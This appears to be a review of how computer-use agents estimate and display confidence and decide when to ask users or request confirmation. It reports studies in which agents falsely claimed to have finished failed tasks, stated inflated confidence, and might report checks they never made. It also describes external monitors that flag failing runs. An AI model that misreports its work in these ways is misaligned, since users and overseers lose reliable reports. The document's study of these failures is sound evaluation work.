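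GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test. Its confidence at the last step had an ECE of between 0.24 and 0.66, depending on the tasks and the prompt. It separated successful runs from failed ones better than the ECE suggests, at least on the standard WebShop tasks, where the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90 under the three prompts. On REAL, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. A developer might be able to make the WebShop forecasts useful by recalibrating them, but recalibration would help less on REAL's more realistic sites.

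The extra questions may also have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Averaged over all models and tasks, success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. Matsnev suggests that the model has to divide a limited amount of reasoning between doing the task and judging itself. In some failed runs, it reasoned at length about whether the request was clear and reasoned little about the action. But with about 2,500 runs per prompt, a fall of 1.6 points could be chance, and the effect varied widely. GPT-5.1's success on REAL fell from 32.1% with the simplest prompt to 19.2% with the fullest, but its success on ALFWorld rose slightly. Anyone adding a confidence prompt should check whether the agent still completes as many tasks.

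### When confidence only measures length

To score a whole run, a developer has to combine the confidence figures from its steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last figure, the average and the lowest. The lowest makes sense if one bad step can ruin the task. Matsnev also multiplied the figures together, which often gave excellent AUROCs on ALFWorld.

To check what the product was measuring, Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidence figures with random numbers between 0 and 1. A second check scored each run as 1 divided by its number of steps. The table shows the AUROCs on ALFWorld.

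| Score for the run | Simplest prompt | Confidence kept in history | Doubt about the request added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the stated confidences | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.900 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| 1 ÷ number of steps | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.991 |

The random numbers did about as well as the real ones, and the step count did better than both. Multiplying numbers below 1 gives a smaller result with every step, and failed runs on ALFWorld were longer than successful ones. Ten steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.35 and thirty steps at 0.9 to 0.04, although the agent was equally confident throughout. (Matsnev's printed formula takes a root that would correct for length, but random numbers could hardly have predicted success with that correction, so the results seem to come from a plain product.)

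On WebShop, the real confidences did add something. Their product scored between 0.78 and 0.88, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for the step count.

Run length is still useful evidence and is easy to record. But because it affects the product of the step confidences, a high AUROC for that product doesn't show that the agent can identify doubtful steps. Developers should compare any confidence score with the step count alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* similarly warns that scores pooled over many steps and tasks can look good because they reflect how far a run has got or how hard the task is. A fairer test compares runs of similar tasks at the same step.

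### Doubt that never reaches the next component

Many agents divide the work among components, such as one that plans the task, one that operates the screen and one that checks the result. Each usually passes on only what it decided. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this makes doubtful decisions look certain.

In their example, a component has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.23. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, with an entropy of 1.10, almost the maximum for three options. In both cases the component sends the first query, so the search tool receives the same text.

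The same thing could happen to the ink order. A planner that finds two addresses almost equally likely writes "deliver to 14 Mill Road". The component that operates the screen may then be justifiably 99% confident that it has selected 14 Mill Road. It could compare the address with earlier orders, but the instruction gives it no reason to. If the agent shows the user that 99%, the figure won't reflect the planner's uncertainty about the address.

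Shi and colleagues tested what information a component could pass on to convey its uncertainty. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer each HotpotQA question 20 times using a web search tool, and counted a question as uncertain if its answers varied widely. They then tested how well a classifier could identify the uncertain questions from the answer alone, or from the answer plus a confidence score, a verbal description of the uncertainty, or the model's hidden states. The classifier did best with the hidden states.

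This supports the claim that the answer alone loses information, but it is weaker evidence against passing a number. The classifier predicted whether the semantic entropy of the 20 answers was high or low, so passing on that entropy would have given it a perfect score, though this would have required 20 attempts. The test also measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were right. Hidden states are of little use to a developer who combines closed models from different companies.

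Keeping earlier confidence figures in the agent's history may not help either. In Matsnev's results, this lowered the AUROC of the final confidence on ALFWorld for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-35B, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, which is close to chance.

Shi and colleagues also object that a single number doesn't show what is wrong or how to fix it. An agent built on any model could address this by passing on the alternatives it rejected, as in "deliver to 14 Mill Road; the account also lists 3 Station Road". The next component, or the user, could then check the one detail in doubt. Nobody seems to have tested this on a computer-use agent.

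### Evidence from web and desktop tasks

Stated confidence looks more useful in web research, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages, and stated their confidence at every step. The AUROC averaged 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through, none of the confidence measures averaged more than 0.60, and even at 90% of the run they were all below 0.70. Stated confidence was too high throughout. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.46 at that point and still 0.34 at the end.

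Li, Yu and colleagues think early confidence is such a poor predictor of success because agents change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. Low confidence halfway through a run often referred to a line of search the agent later dropped. On command-line tasks, where actions alter files and are harder to abandon, agents changed approach less often, and the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. Desktop tasks may be similar, because saved files and sent emails also persist, but the study didn't include them.

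The final AUROC on the command-line tasks was between 0.79 and 0.87, well above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished code. Differences in the models and tasks may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that the command-line agents had seen the results of their commands, while the reviewers could only read the code.

The most detailed evidence for desktop tasks comes from *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the Argus benchmark. Their agent, which ran on the model qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks. It ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success and never used the command for reporting failure. When it claimed to have finished, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 45% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent.

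Kumar and colleagues' monitor looks for signs of trouble from outside instead of asking the agent. It counts the tokens the agent writes and checks for repeated actions, unusual timing, unexpected screens and phrases such as "not working". Over the whole run, its AUROC was 0.83. The token count alone reached 0.80, and the difference could be due to chance. So on the desktop, too, much of the available signal is that failing runs are longer. Token probabilities added nothing beyond length, and a model that judged single screenshots did no better than guessing.

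Some of the risk of failure can be detected early. Before the agent's first action, the effort it had spent checking whether the task was possible predicted task success with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding details of the plan raised the AUROC to 0.74, and by step 15 it was 0.81.

A second version of the monitor raises an alarm during the run. It keeps a running total W of the evidence of trouble, S, at each step:

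new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5)

Repeated trouble raises W until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm, but the effect of a single odd step soon fades. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that false alarms would be rare. At one setting, the alarm caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs.

The monitor is much worse at detecting failures that happen quickly and show few signs of trouble. At the same setting, it caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several programs, 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan smoothly but was wrong about which styles to use. Using the wrong office address would be a similar error, with no sign of it in the agent's behaviour.

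Most of the other evidence concerns whether an agent's claim to have finished is true. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) made web tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared almost every run finished, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Three agents that used only the graphical interface declared 38% to 51% of their runs finished, and 65% to 94% of those runs had failed. In *StressWeb* (2026), which also altered web pages, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) goes beyond such claims and predicts failure from the visible part of a run, using 2,183 web runs by five models.

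This is weak evidence for putting a percentage on a whole desktop task. A claim of success doesn't give a probability, and *CURA* mainly tests how well its scores rank runs and how often its alarm is right. Its results come from 71 failures of one agent on one benchmark. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner without adjusting the monitor, the AUROC dropped to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate tripled, so changing the model requires a new threshold here too.

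## Deciding when to act, ask or stop

An agent that can estimate how likely it is to be right still needs a rule for using that estimate. The usual rule is a threshold, a confidence level below which the agent asks, stops or hands over instead of acting. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it should be higher for making a payment than for opening a menu.

### The cost rule

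Suppose the agent has a probability p of being right, a mistake costs the user C seconds to undo, and a question costs the user A seconds to answer. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If the user's answer always prevents the mistake, asking costs A. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × C > A, which is the same as p < 1 − A ÷ C

The table applies this to a question that takes 10 seconds.

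| Possible mistake | Time to undo it | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong menu | 20 seconds | 50% |
| Putting the wrong ink in the basket | 1 minute | 83% |
| Making a wrong payment | 1 hour | 99.7% |

An agent that is 95% sure should open the menu and fill the shopping basket, but ask the user before it pays. If a mistake would take less than 10 seconds to undo, it is not worth asking first.

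Eric Horvitz used this reasoning in a 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the software and the user can each take the lead. He compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that picked out scheduling tasks from a user's emails (Peng, Li and colleagues, *Morae*, 2025).

The simple rule holds only if asking always prevents the mistake. If asking prevents only a share r of mistakes, the agent should ask when r × (1 − p) × C > A. When r is one half, the threshold for the payment falls only from 99.7% to 99.4%, but the agent should no longer ask about the 20-second slip, however confident it is. When r is zero, asking doesn't help, however serious the mistake, so the agent can only act, find another way to check, or stop and hand the task back. If finishing the order by hand takes the user five minutes, stopping is better than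 making the payment when confidence is below about 92%.

No method described so far estimates confidence accurately enough for a threshold as high as 99.7%. Suppose an agent reports 99.8% confidence before payments but is right only 95% of the time. It will never ask, and errors will waste an average of 180 seconds per payment, which a 10-second question could have avoided. A developer would also need to see about 1,080 payments in a row without a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.28%. In practice, then, the rule means always asking before a payment.

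### Choosing a threshold from past errors

A developer may find it easier to set a limit on errors than to judge how bad each one would be. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) sets such a limit for single clicks, using a method that also works on closed models.

The model first produces ten clicks, with some randomness, for the same screenshot and instruction. SafeGround lays a grid over the screen, groups the clicks into regions, and scores each region by the density of its clicks. It then computes three measures of how divided the clicks are among the regions. In the formulas, S₁ and S₂ are the two highest region scores, and s is a region's share of the total score.

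ambiguity = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) ÷ S₁

dispersion = −Σ s × ln(s) ÷ ln(number of regions)

lack of concentration = 1 − Σ s²

The final uncertainty score is 0.2 × ambiguity + 0.2 × dispersion + 0.6 × lack of concentration. Ambiguity is high when the two leading regions have similar shares. Dispersion is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that an even split gives 1. Lack of concentration depends most on the leading region.

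If "Add to basket" has 80% of the total score and "Buy now" has 20%, the three measures are 0.25, 0.72 and 0.32, and the uncertainty is 0.39. If the score is split evenly between the two buttons, the measures are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.70.

To set the threshold, the developer uses a separate set of clicks with known targets. For each possible threshold, they count the clicks it would accept and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so SafeGround uses an upper bound instead. This is the highest true error rate that would produce so few errors at least 5% of the time.

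SafeGround picks the loosest threshold whose upper bound on the error rate is within the developer's limit. If 10 of the 200 clicks accepted at a threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper bound is about 8%, so the threshold would pass a 10% limit but fail a 5% one. With 2 errors in 40 clicks, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is about 15% because the sample is smaller.

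Strictly, the bound holds only for a single threshold fixed in advance, and trying many makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. When Wang and colleagues repeated the split between calibration and test clicks 100 times, the error rate among accepted clicks still stayed below the limit. A developer can check the chosen threshold on new clicks to guard against accepting a bad one.

Wang and colleagues tested six models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the set of hard desktop tasks. When a click was too uncertain, they passed the task to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than to a person. The table shows the results with a small model, Holo1.5-7B.

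| Who clicks | Limit on errors among accepted clicks | Correct clicks overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | none | 53.28% |
| Holo alone | none | 52.41% |
| Holo, with Gemini for uncertain clicks | 34% | 58.66% |
| Holo, with Gemini for uncertain clicks | 42% | 55.73% |
| Holo, with Gemini for uncertain clicks | 50% | 52.41% |

The best combination beats Gemini alone by 5.38 points, so the uncertainty score helps decide which model should handle each click. At an error limit of 50%, Holo handles every click because its own error rate is about 48%.

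But the best result comes with an error limit of 34%, which allows about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong. The limit doesn't cover the clicks that go to Gemini, and about 41% of all clicks missed. If a wrong click on a payment button creates an hour's work, a 34% chance of error adds about 20 minutes of work per click on average. The cost rule allows an error rate of about 0.3% there, over 100 times lower.

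Setting a stricter limit in SafeGround may not help, because there may be no threshold that meets it. For one of the six models, GTA1-7B, no threshold could meet even a 42% limit. When the samples agree on the wrong place, no threshold can separate that click from a correct one. The method does at least detect that a limit can't be met before anyone uses the agent. Easier screens would allow stricter limits, but these too would hold only on average, not for payment buttons in particular.

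The procedure for choosing the threshold works with any score, so a developer who can see token probabilities could use it with PACE.

### Handing difficult steps to a person

*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a phone agent to score each of its own actions and hand over when the score is low. The researchers had OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a small open model for graphical interfaces, attempt tasks on real phones. At every step, GPT-4o chose its own action and graded the smaller model's action from 1 (certain to fail) to 5 (certain to work). If the grade was below 5, GPT-4o's action replaced the smaller model's so the run could continue. After cleaning up these records, the researchers trained the small model to output an action followed by a score. In use, the agent hands over any step it scores below 4.

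On the researchers' own test tasks, OS-Kairos succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the original model. No person took part in this test. Whenever the agent handed over a step, the evaluation filled in the correct action from the recorded run and counted the step as correct. An agent that handed over every step would therefore have scored 100%.

The result means little unless we know how often the agent handed over, which we can estimate from the figures Cheng and colleagues report. The agent's choice between acting and handing over was right for 87% of all steps, 96% of the steps it kept and 71% of the steps it handed over. These percentages are consistent with it handing over about 37% of steps. Their formula could also mean that 71% is the share of difficult steps it recognised, in which case it handed over about 29%. The tasks had about five steps each, so the simulated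 helper stepped in between one and two times per task.

Training on the same tasks also accounts for part of the gain. When Cheng and colleagues trained the original model on them without handovers, it succeeded 55.9% of the time. The scoring was also lenient. A click counted as correct if it landed within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded one, a distance that can include the next button on a phone.

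A smaller test used 50 instructions on real phones, with either a person or GPT-4o taking over the difficult steps.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by GPT-4o | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by a person | 70% |

The 70% figure is a better guide than the 88.2% to what a user could expect, although with 50 tasks it could be off by 13 points either way. Recognising a difficult step did little good when the helper was GPT-4o, which often failed at these tasks itself.

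The agent can also ask for too much help. On Meta-GUI, a benchmark of phone tasks unlike those the original model knew, OS-Kairos scored 87.7% and the original model scored 0.4%. But in one example from Cheng and colleagues, OS-Kairos requested help at nearly every step. It was probably right to ask, but the user would have been doing the task themselves.

The reliability of the scores depends on the quality of the grades they are based on. When Qwen-VL-Max replaced GPT-4o as the grader of actions, the agent's accuracy in deciding whether to act or hand over fell from 87% to 58%.

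### Doubts that a user can settle

OS-Kairos hands control to the user for different reasons. In one example task, the agent can't press a filter button properly, and in another it lacks information that only the user has. Its single score doesn't distinguish between the two. A user can easily answer "Which address?" but can't usefully answer "Is the button at pixel 502 or 602?" They could press the button themselves, but then the agent saves them less work. Under the cost rule, r is close to 1 for the address question and close to 0 for the pixel question.

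Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, build this distinction into a phone agent called RecAgent. To find the right element on a crowded screen, RecAgent first narrows the list of elements to those that match the current subgoal by keyword, by meaning or in a language model's judgement. After it acts, another component compares the new screen with the old one. If the action had no useful effect, the agent goes back, removes that element from the list and tries another, all without telling the user.

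After a step succeeds, a separate component decides whether the agent needs something from the user. The model makes this decision as a yes-or-no judgement, without a confidence figure or threshold. For a coffee order, the agent might ask how sweet the coffee should be and then add the answer to its next subgoal.

RecAgent completed 47.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, slightly ahead of the best competing agent at 47.4%. That result doesn't show whether RecAgent asks at the right moments. Trying another element after a failed action is safe only when the agent can undo that action. If the agent pressed "Buy now" by mistake, going back a page wouldn't cancel the order.

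### Pausing at choices that belong to the user

An agent can be confident about its next click because it has missed a choice the user should make. Peng and colleagues found many such cases when four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but 295 of those reports were wrong. In 182 of these, the agent had left a detail at its default or picked one of several options that fitted the request. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose among equally cheap flavours without mentioning the others. In interviews about such tasks, participants had been unaware of the alternatives 95% of the time. A sighted user who isn't watching the screen could miss them just as easily.

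Peng and colleagues' agent, Morae, looks for these choices at every step. It first carries out any actions needed to reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price. It then checks a series of questions, such as whether several products fit the request or whether the request leaves out a detail. If any answer is yes, it collects any information the user still needs to choose, then pauses and presents the options.

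The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded on those if it paused at exactly the step that human reviewers had marked, and on the rest if it finished the task without pausing. The researchers compared Morae with three simpler versions of itself and with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time.

| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when none was needed | Share of pauses that were right | Share of needed pauses made |
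|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions written once, at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| New questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

A model that is simply told to pause when it is unsure misses four out of five needed pauses. Many choices only become visible later in a task, so the agent can't ask everything at the start, though that would be more convenient for the user. In these tasks, the right moment to pause came at step 3.8 on average.

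Morae pauses more often than Operator when a pause is needed, but completes fewer of the tasks that don't need one. Its overall lead (55.2% against 53.1%) therefore depends on the mix of tasks. In the week-long study, about 32% of the feasible tasks involved a choice the user wasn't asked about. With that mix, Operator would succeed on about 54% of tasks and Morae on about 51%. The two also ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pausing method.

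With a success rate, a needless pause and a wrong purchase also count as equally bad. Four in ten of Morae's pauses were needless or mistimed. That is a good rate when the agent is about to spend the user's money, though a poor one when it is choosing a page layout. In another study, ten blind or low-vision participants completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator or a fully automatic agent, and made choices that better matched their preferences.

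### How a question changes later checking

Answering a question can make people less careful about what comes next. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which 180 people used a chat assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Every participant saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

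| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions left participants more satisfied, and they asked for fewer changes based on their preferences (11% of recommendations, down from 19%). But they also accepted more of the wrong recommendations and felt less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant hardly differed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change.

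Participants accepted 60% of the wrong recommendations when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. The recommendation matched the answer but had a delivery time of two weeks, when the user needed the lock within one. Participants may have taken the question as a sign that the assistant had dealt with the whole matter. A recommendation may also look better when it fits a stated preference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

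For the ink order, this suggests that a user who has just answered "Which address?" may look less closely at the delivery details, so the agent should recheck them itself. The effect also increases the expected time lost by asking. Suppose that one order in ten still contains an error that takes an hour to fix, and that a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept the error. Asking then adds an average of about 47 seconds of repair time per order, more than the 10 seconds the question takes. These participants had no real money at stake and were reading short texts, so the effect on someone supervising an agent could be larger or smaller.

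### Confirmations in products

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, and asks for confirmation to get permission for an action it has already chosen. Current products mostly request confirmation based on what an action could do, regardless of how confident the agent is.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research interface for supervising agents, whose developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or sometimes irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling never is and needs no approval. Clicking a button sometimes is, so a language model checks each click and decides whether the user should see it first.

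Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works mainly through commands and files, but it also asks users to confirm some actions. The *Claude Code* page in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as actions that need permission. By default, users approve actions one at a time, but they can switch to automatic approval.

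The cost rule supports this approach at both extremes. Scrolling is so easy to undo that even a very unsure agent should go ahead, and a payment is so hard to undo that no available confidence score is good enough to justify acting without asking. Confidence can matter for the actions in between, such as choosing a product or filling in a form. A developer could have the agent always confirm irreversible actions and use a confidence threshold for the rest.

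If an agent asks for confirmation only before consequential actions, the user may miss its earlier mistakes. For example, an agent might pick the wrong address without asking, because the choice is easy to reverse at that point, and ask for confirmation only when it places the order. The user can then catch the mistake only if the confirmation includes the address.

An agent's developer also has to guess which actions matter on each site. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) points out that a bank and a news site need different approvals, and argues that website operators should help define them. A shop could then mark its "Buy now" button as a purchase, so the agent wouldn't have to infer this from the label.

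### How often an agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, across about 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. A separate sample shows the most common reasons for stopping.

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
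|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A user can settle most of these matters. Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. This is weak evidence of calibration, because a complex task also gives Claude more reasons to ask. A better test would check whether the agent asks when it would otherwise make a mistake. Claude also did the classifying, and the findings may not apply to other users, since programmers may be more willing to answer questions than someone ordering ink.

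### Interruptions and habitual approval

The estimate of 10 seconds per question only holds if the user is at the screen and still remembers the task. If they are in a meeting, the agent may wait an hour for a one-word answer. That delay matters little if nobody needs the ink today, but a lot if a sale ends at noon. The agent can save time by continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It could compare prices and fill the basket while it waits to hear which address to use, as long as it doesn't place the order.

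Frequent confirmations soon use up the time the agent is meant to save. At 10 seconds each, approving all of the roughly 318 tool calls in an OSWorld 2.0 task would take 53 minutes, more than half the time a skilled person needs for the median task. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API appear irreversible. If the same share held for desktop tasks, an agent that confirmed only those actions would ask two or three times per task. The desktop share may well differ, since almost half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering.

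People also change how they respond to confirmations as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

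That may be true of many programmers, who can often undo an agent's edits. It is less reassuring for computer-use agents, because nobody can interrupt a payment that has already gone through. The figures also can't show whether the people who still approved each action read the requests. Some may have approved them out of habit, and others may have switched to automatic approval because they were tired of being asked.

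Habitual approval lowers r, the share of mistakes that asking prevents. Suppose the agent is 95% sure about a payment, and the expected loss from a mistake is 180 seconds. A 10-second confirmation is then worthwhile if the user would catch more than about 6% of the mistakes. Even a fairly inattentive user may do that. But a user who has just approved 40 harmless clicks may press "Approve" on the next request without reading it, or may have turned the requests off. Each needless confirmation therefore takes 10 seconds and also makes the user less likely to read the one about the payment.

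## Showing confidence on screen while the agent works

An agent can show its doubt on screen and keep working while the user decides whether to step in, whereas a question or a confirmation request stops the work until the user replies. Displays therefore suit doubts too small to justify an interruption, as long as someone sees them in time.

The table lists the main designs, as they might look in the ink order.

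| Design | What the user sees | What drives it | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% likely to be the office address" | A calibrated probability | Chatbot answers, a simulated car |
| Label | "Low confidence: address" | Confidence sorted into bands | Chatbot answers |
| Mark on the target | An outline around "Add to basket" before the click | Doubt about the position of the click | Highlighted text and code only |
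| Transparent, glowing or "ghost" element | A faint "3 Station Road" beside the chosen address | The alternatives the agent considered | No known test |
| Ranked alternatives | Both addresses, the likelier one first | Relative confidence in the options | Options offered by a web agent, but not their order |
| Hesitation | The pointer pauses over a button | Confidence in the next action | A simulated car, a robot arm |
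| Unchecked item | "Delivery date not checked" | The log of the agent's actions | No known test |
| Status colour | A small window turns yellow | The number of failed steps in a row | A computer-use agent, together with other features |

### Percentages and labels

A percentage is the most exact of these displays, so it needs the most accurate data. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success, and users who saw those forecasts would probably have checked the agents' work too little. A raw score such as PACE isn't a probability until the developer has compared it with results.

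Apple's 2019 guidelines discourage showing confidence as a bare number in most cases. According to Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, Apple advises developers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, and then to translate them into ideas people already understand. Apple recommends numbers where people expect statistics. Elsewhere it prefers ranking the results or, if confidence must appear directly, using categories such as "high" and "low". These recommendations come from experienced designers rather than from experiments.

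With labels, the developer still has to choose where each band begins. If "high" means anything above 90%, it covers both an address that is 91% likely to be right and one that is 99.9% likely, which the cost rule treats very differently before a payment. It makes more sense to base the bands on what the user should do, because "Check the address before paying" is more useful than "medium confidence". Apple similarly advises conveying confidence as a suggestion that people can act on.

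Whether the agent shows its confidence as a number or a label may not matter much, because the format made little difference to people's ratings in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. With either format, the agent needs to state what the confidence refers to.

Apple advises that apps generally not show results when low confidence means those results are poor. This works for a restaurant suggestion, because the user loses nothing by not seeing it, but it doesn't carry over well to agents. If an agent ordering ink hides its uncertainty about the address, it will still send the ink, possibly to the wrong place.

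### Marks, transparent elements and ghosts

An agent can also mark the item on screen that it is unsure about. Before clicking "Add to basket", it could outline the button, or outline two buttons if its sampled clicks were split between them. The conformal circles from the Argus benchmark would be too large for this on hard screens. A mark on a button also disappears when the agent clicks, which may be only a fraction of a second after the mark appears, so marks are more useful on things that stay in view, such as the delivery address in the order summary.

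Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, proposes three ways to mark inferred choices when users analyse data by chat, where the model often has to guess which filter the user wants. A glowing border marks a setting that the system inferred and the user should verify. A partly transparent panel means that the interpretation is uncertain. A "ghost" duplicate shows another possible interpretation.

In the ink order, the agent could put a glowing border around "14 Mill Road" and show "3 Station Road" faintly beside it. The user could then recognise the right address without having to remember that there was a second one. To show both, the agent would need to keep the alternatives it rejected, which many agents lose when one component passes its decision to the next.

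Reddy doesn't test these marks on users, and their meaning isn't obvious. Many programs fade a button to show that it is unavailable, so people may think they can't select a transparent address. A short label such as "guessed" would reduce that risk. A computer-use agent also usually works in other people's software and can't restyle the shop's page. It would have to draw its marks on top of the page or show its choices in its own window.

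Another of Reddy's designs would suit such a window. The "state rail" is a sidebar that keeps every active setting in view as a tag, which the user can remove with a click. Reddy justifies it with a simple model of mental overload:

overload = max(0, relevant items − visible items − items the user can hold in mind)

Suppose a user has to check eight details of the ink order: product, capacity, quantity, seller, price, address, payment card and delivery date. If a chat shows one detail at a time and the user can hold about four in mind, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. Keeping four details on screen reduces it to zero. Reddy uses the same numbers as an illustration and says they need testing. An agent's sidebar could list only the choices the user didn't make, such as "Address: 14 Mill Road (guessed)".

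Reddy warns that showing confidence on every element may itself increase mental load, and recommends showing doubt only when it matters to the user's decision, with details available on request. In a run of 318 tool calls, marking confidence on even one in ten would produce about 32 marks.

### Ranked alternatives

An agent can show relative confidence without a number by listing the options from most to least likely. It could get the order by planning the task several times. If seven of ten plans use Mill Road and three use Station Road, the agent lists Mill Road first. This can work even when the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, because the order depends only on which option scores higher.

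Apple's guidelines, as Zhao and Xu list them, say to put the most likely option first, avoid offering too many, and describe how similar options differ. They also suggest selecting the first option by default where that makes sense. It may not make sense for an address, because a user in the habit of approving requests could accept the default without reading it. The agent should therefore leave both addresses unselected when the next step is a payment.

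The list only helps if it contains the right answer, so it also needs an "Other address" option in case the company has just moved and the new address isn't saved in the account. Peng and colleagues built a web agent, Morae, that also offers people options, but they tested the options together with the agent's pauses, and their study doesn't show whether the order of the options made any difference.

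### Hesitation before an action

People often show doubt by slowing down, and an agent could do the same by holding the pointer over a button before clicking. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a car with either high or low confidence that it had correctly detected their intention to cross.

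In two of the four conditions, a screen on the front of the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, and the car braked smoothly. In the other two, the car showed no number and slowed down, sped up and slowed down again before stopping. The unsure version did this more abruptly, dropping from 11 metres per second to 2 and rising to 7, while the confident version dropped to 4 and rose to 6.

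Participants found the number easier to notice and more intuitive than the hesitant movement, and it made them feel safer and trust the car more. Nineteen preferred the number and seven preferred the movement. When asked what the movement meant, seven people mentioned uncertainty or hesitation, while others thought the car had a fault, was changing its mind or was confused. Four people mistook the number for the car's battery level, though.

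The comparison is biased towards the number, because the hesitating car braked unevenly even when it was meant to be confident. People may have disliked the jerky braking more than the missing number. On average, the hesitating cars also seemed less confident than the car displaying 20%, and Luo and colleagues think this may be because the car with the display braked more smoothly. The car always stopped, so the experiment couldn't show whether either signal helped people avoid a dangerous crossing. The higher trust doesn't prove that the signal was better either, since people should trust a car less when it is only 20% confident.

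For a computer-use agent, hesitation would probably be even harder to interpret. A pointer that stops over "Buy now" because the agent is unsure looks the same as one waiting for a slow page. Pausing for two seconds before each step would also add ten minutes to a 300-step run. A pause before a risky click can still be worthwhile because it gives a user who is watching time to press "Stop". A few words beside the pointer could explain the pause.

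### Naming what the agent did not check

An agent can also state which details it hasn't verified, as in "The delivery date has not been checked." A program can generate this message from the log of the run, for example by listing each field that the agent filled in but never read back. The message doesn't depend on the agent's confidence estimates, so it is correct even if they are useless, and it gives the user something specific to check.

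The model shouldn't write the sentence from memory, because it might report a check it never made. The program also has to list only some unchecked details, because agents check so little of their work that a complete list would be very long. For the ink order, it could cover only the product, address, price and delivery date.

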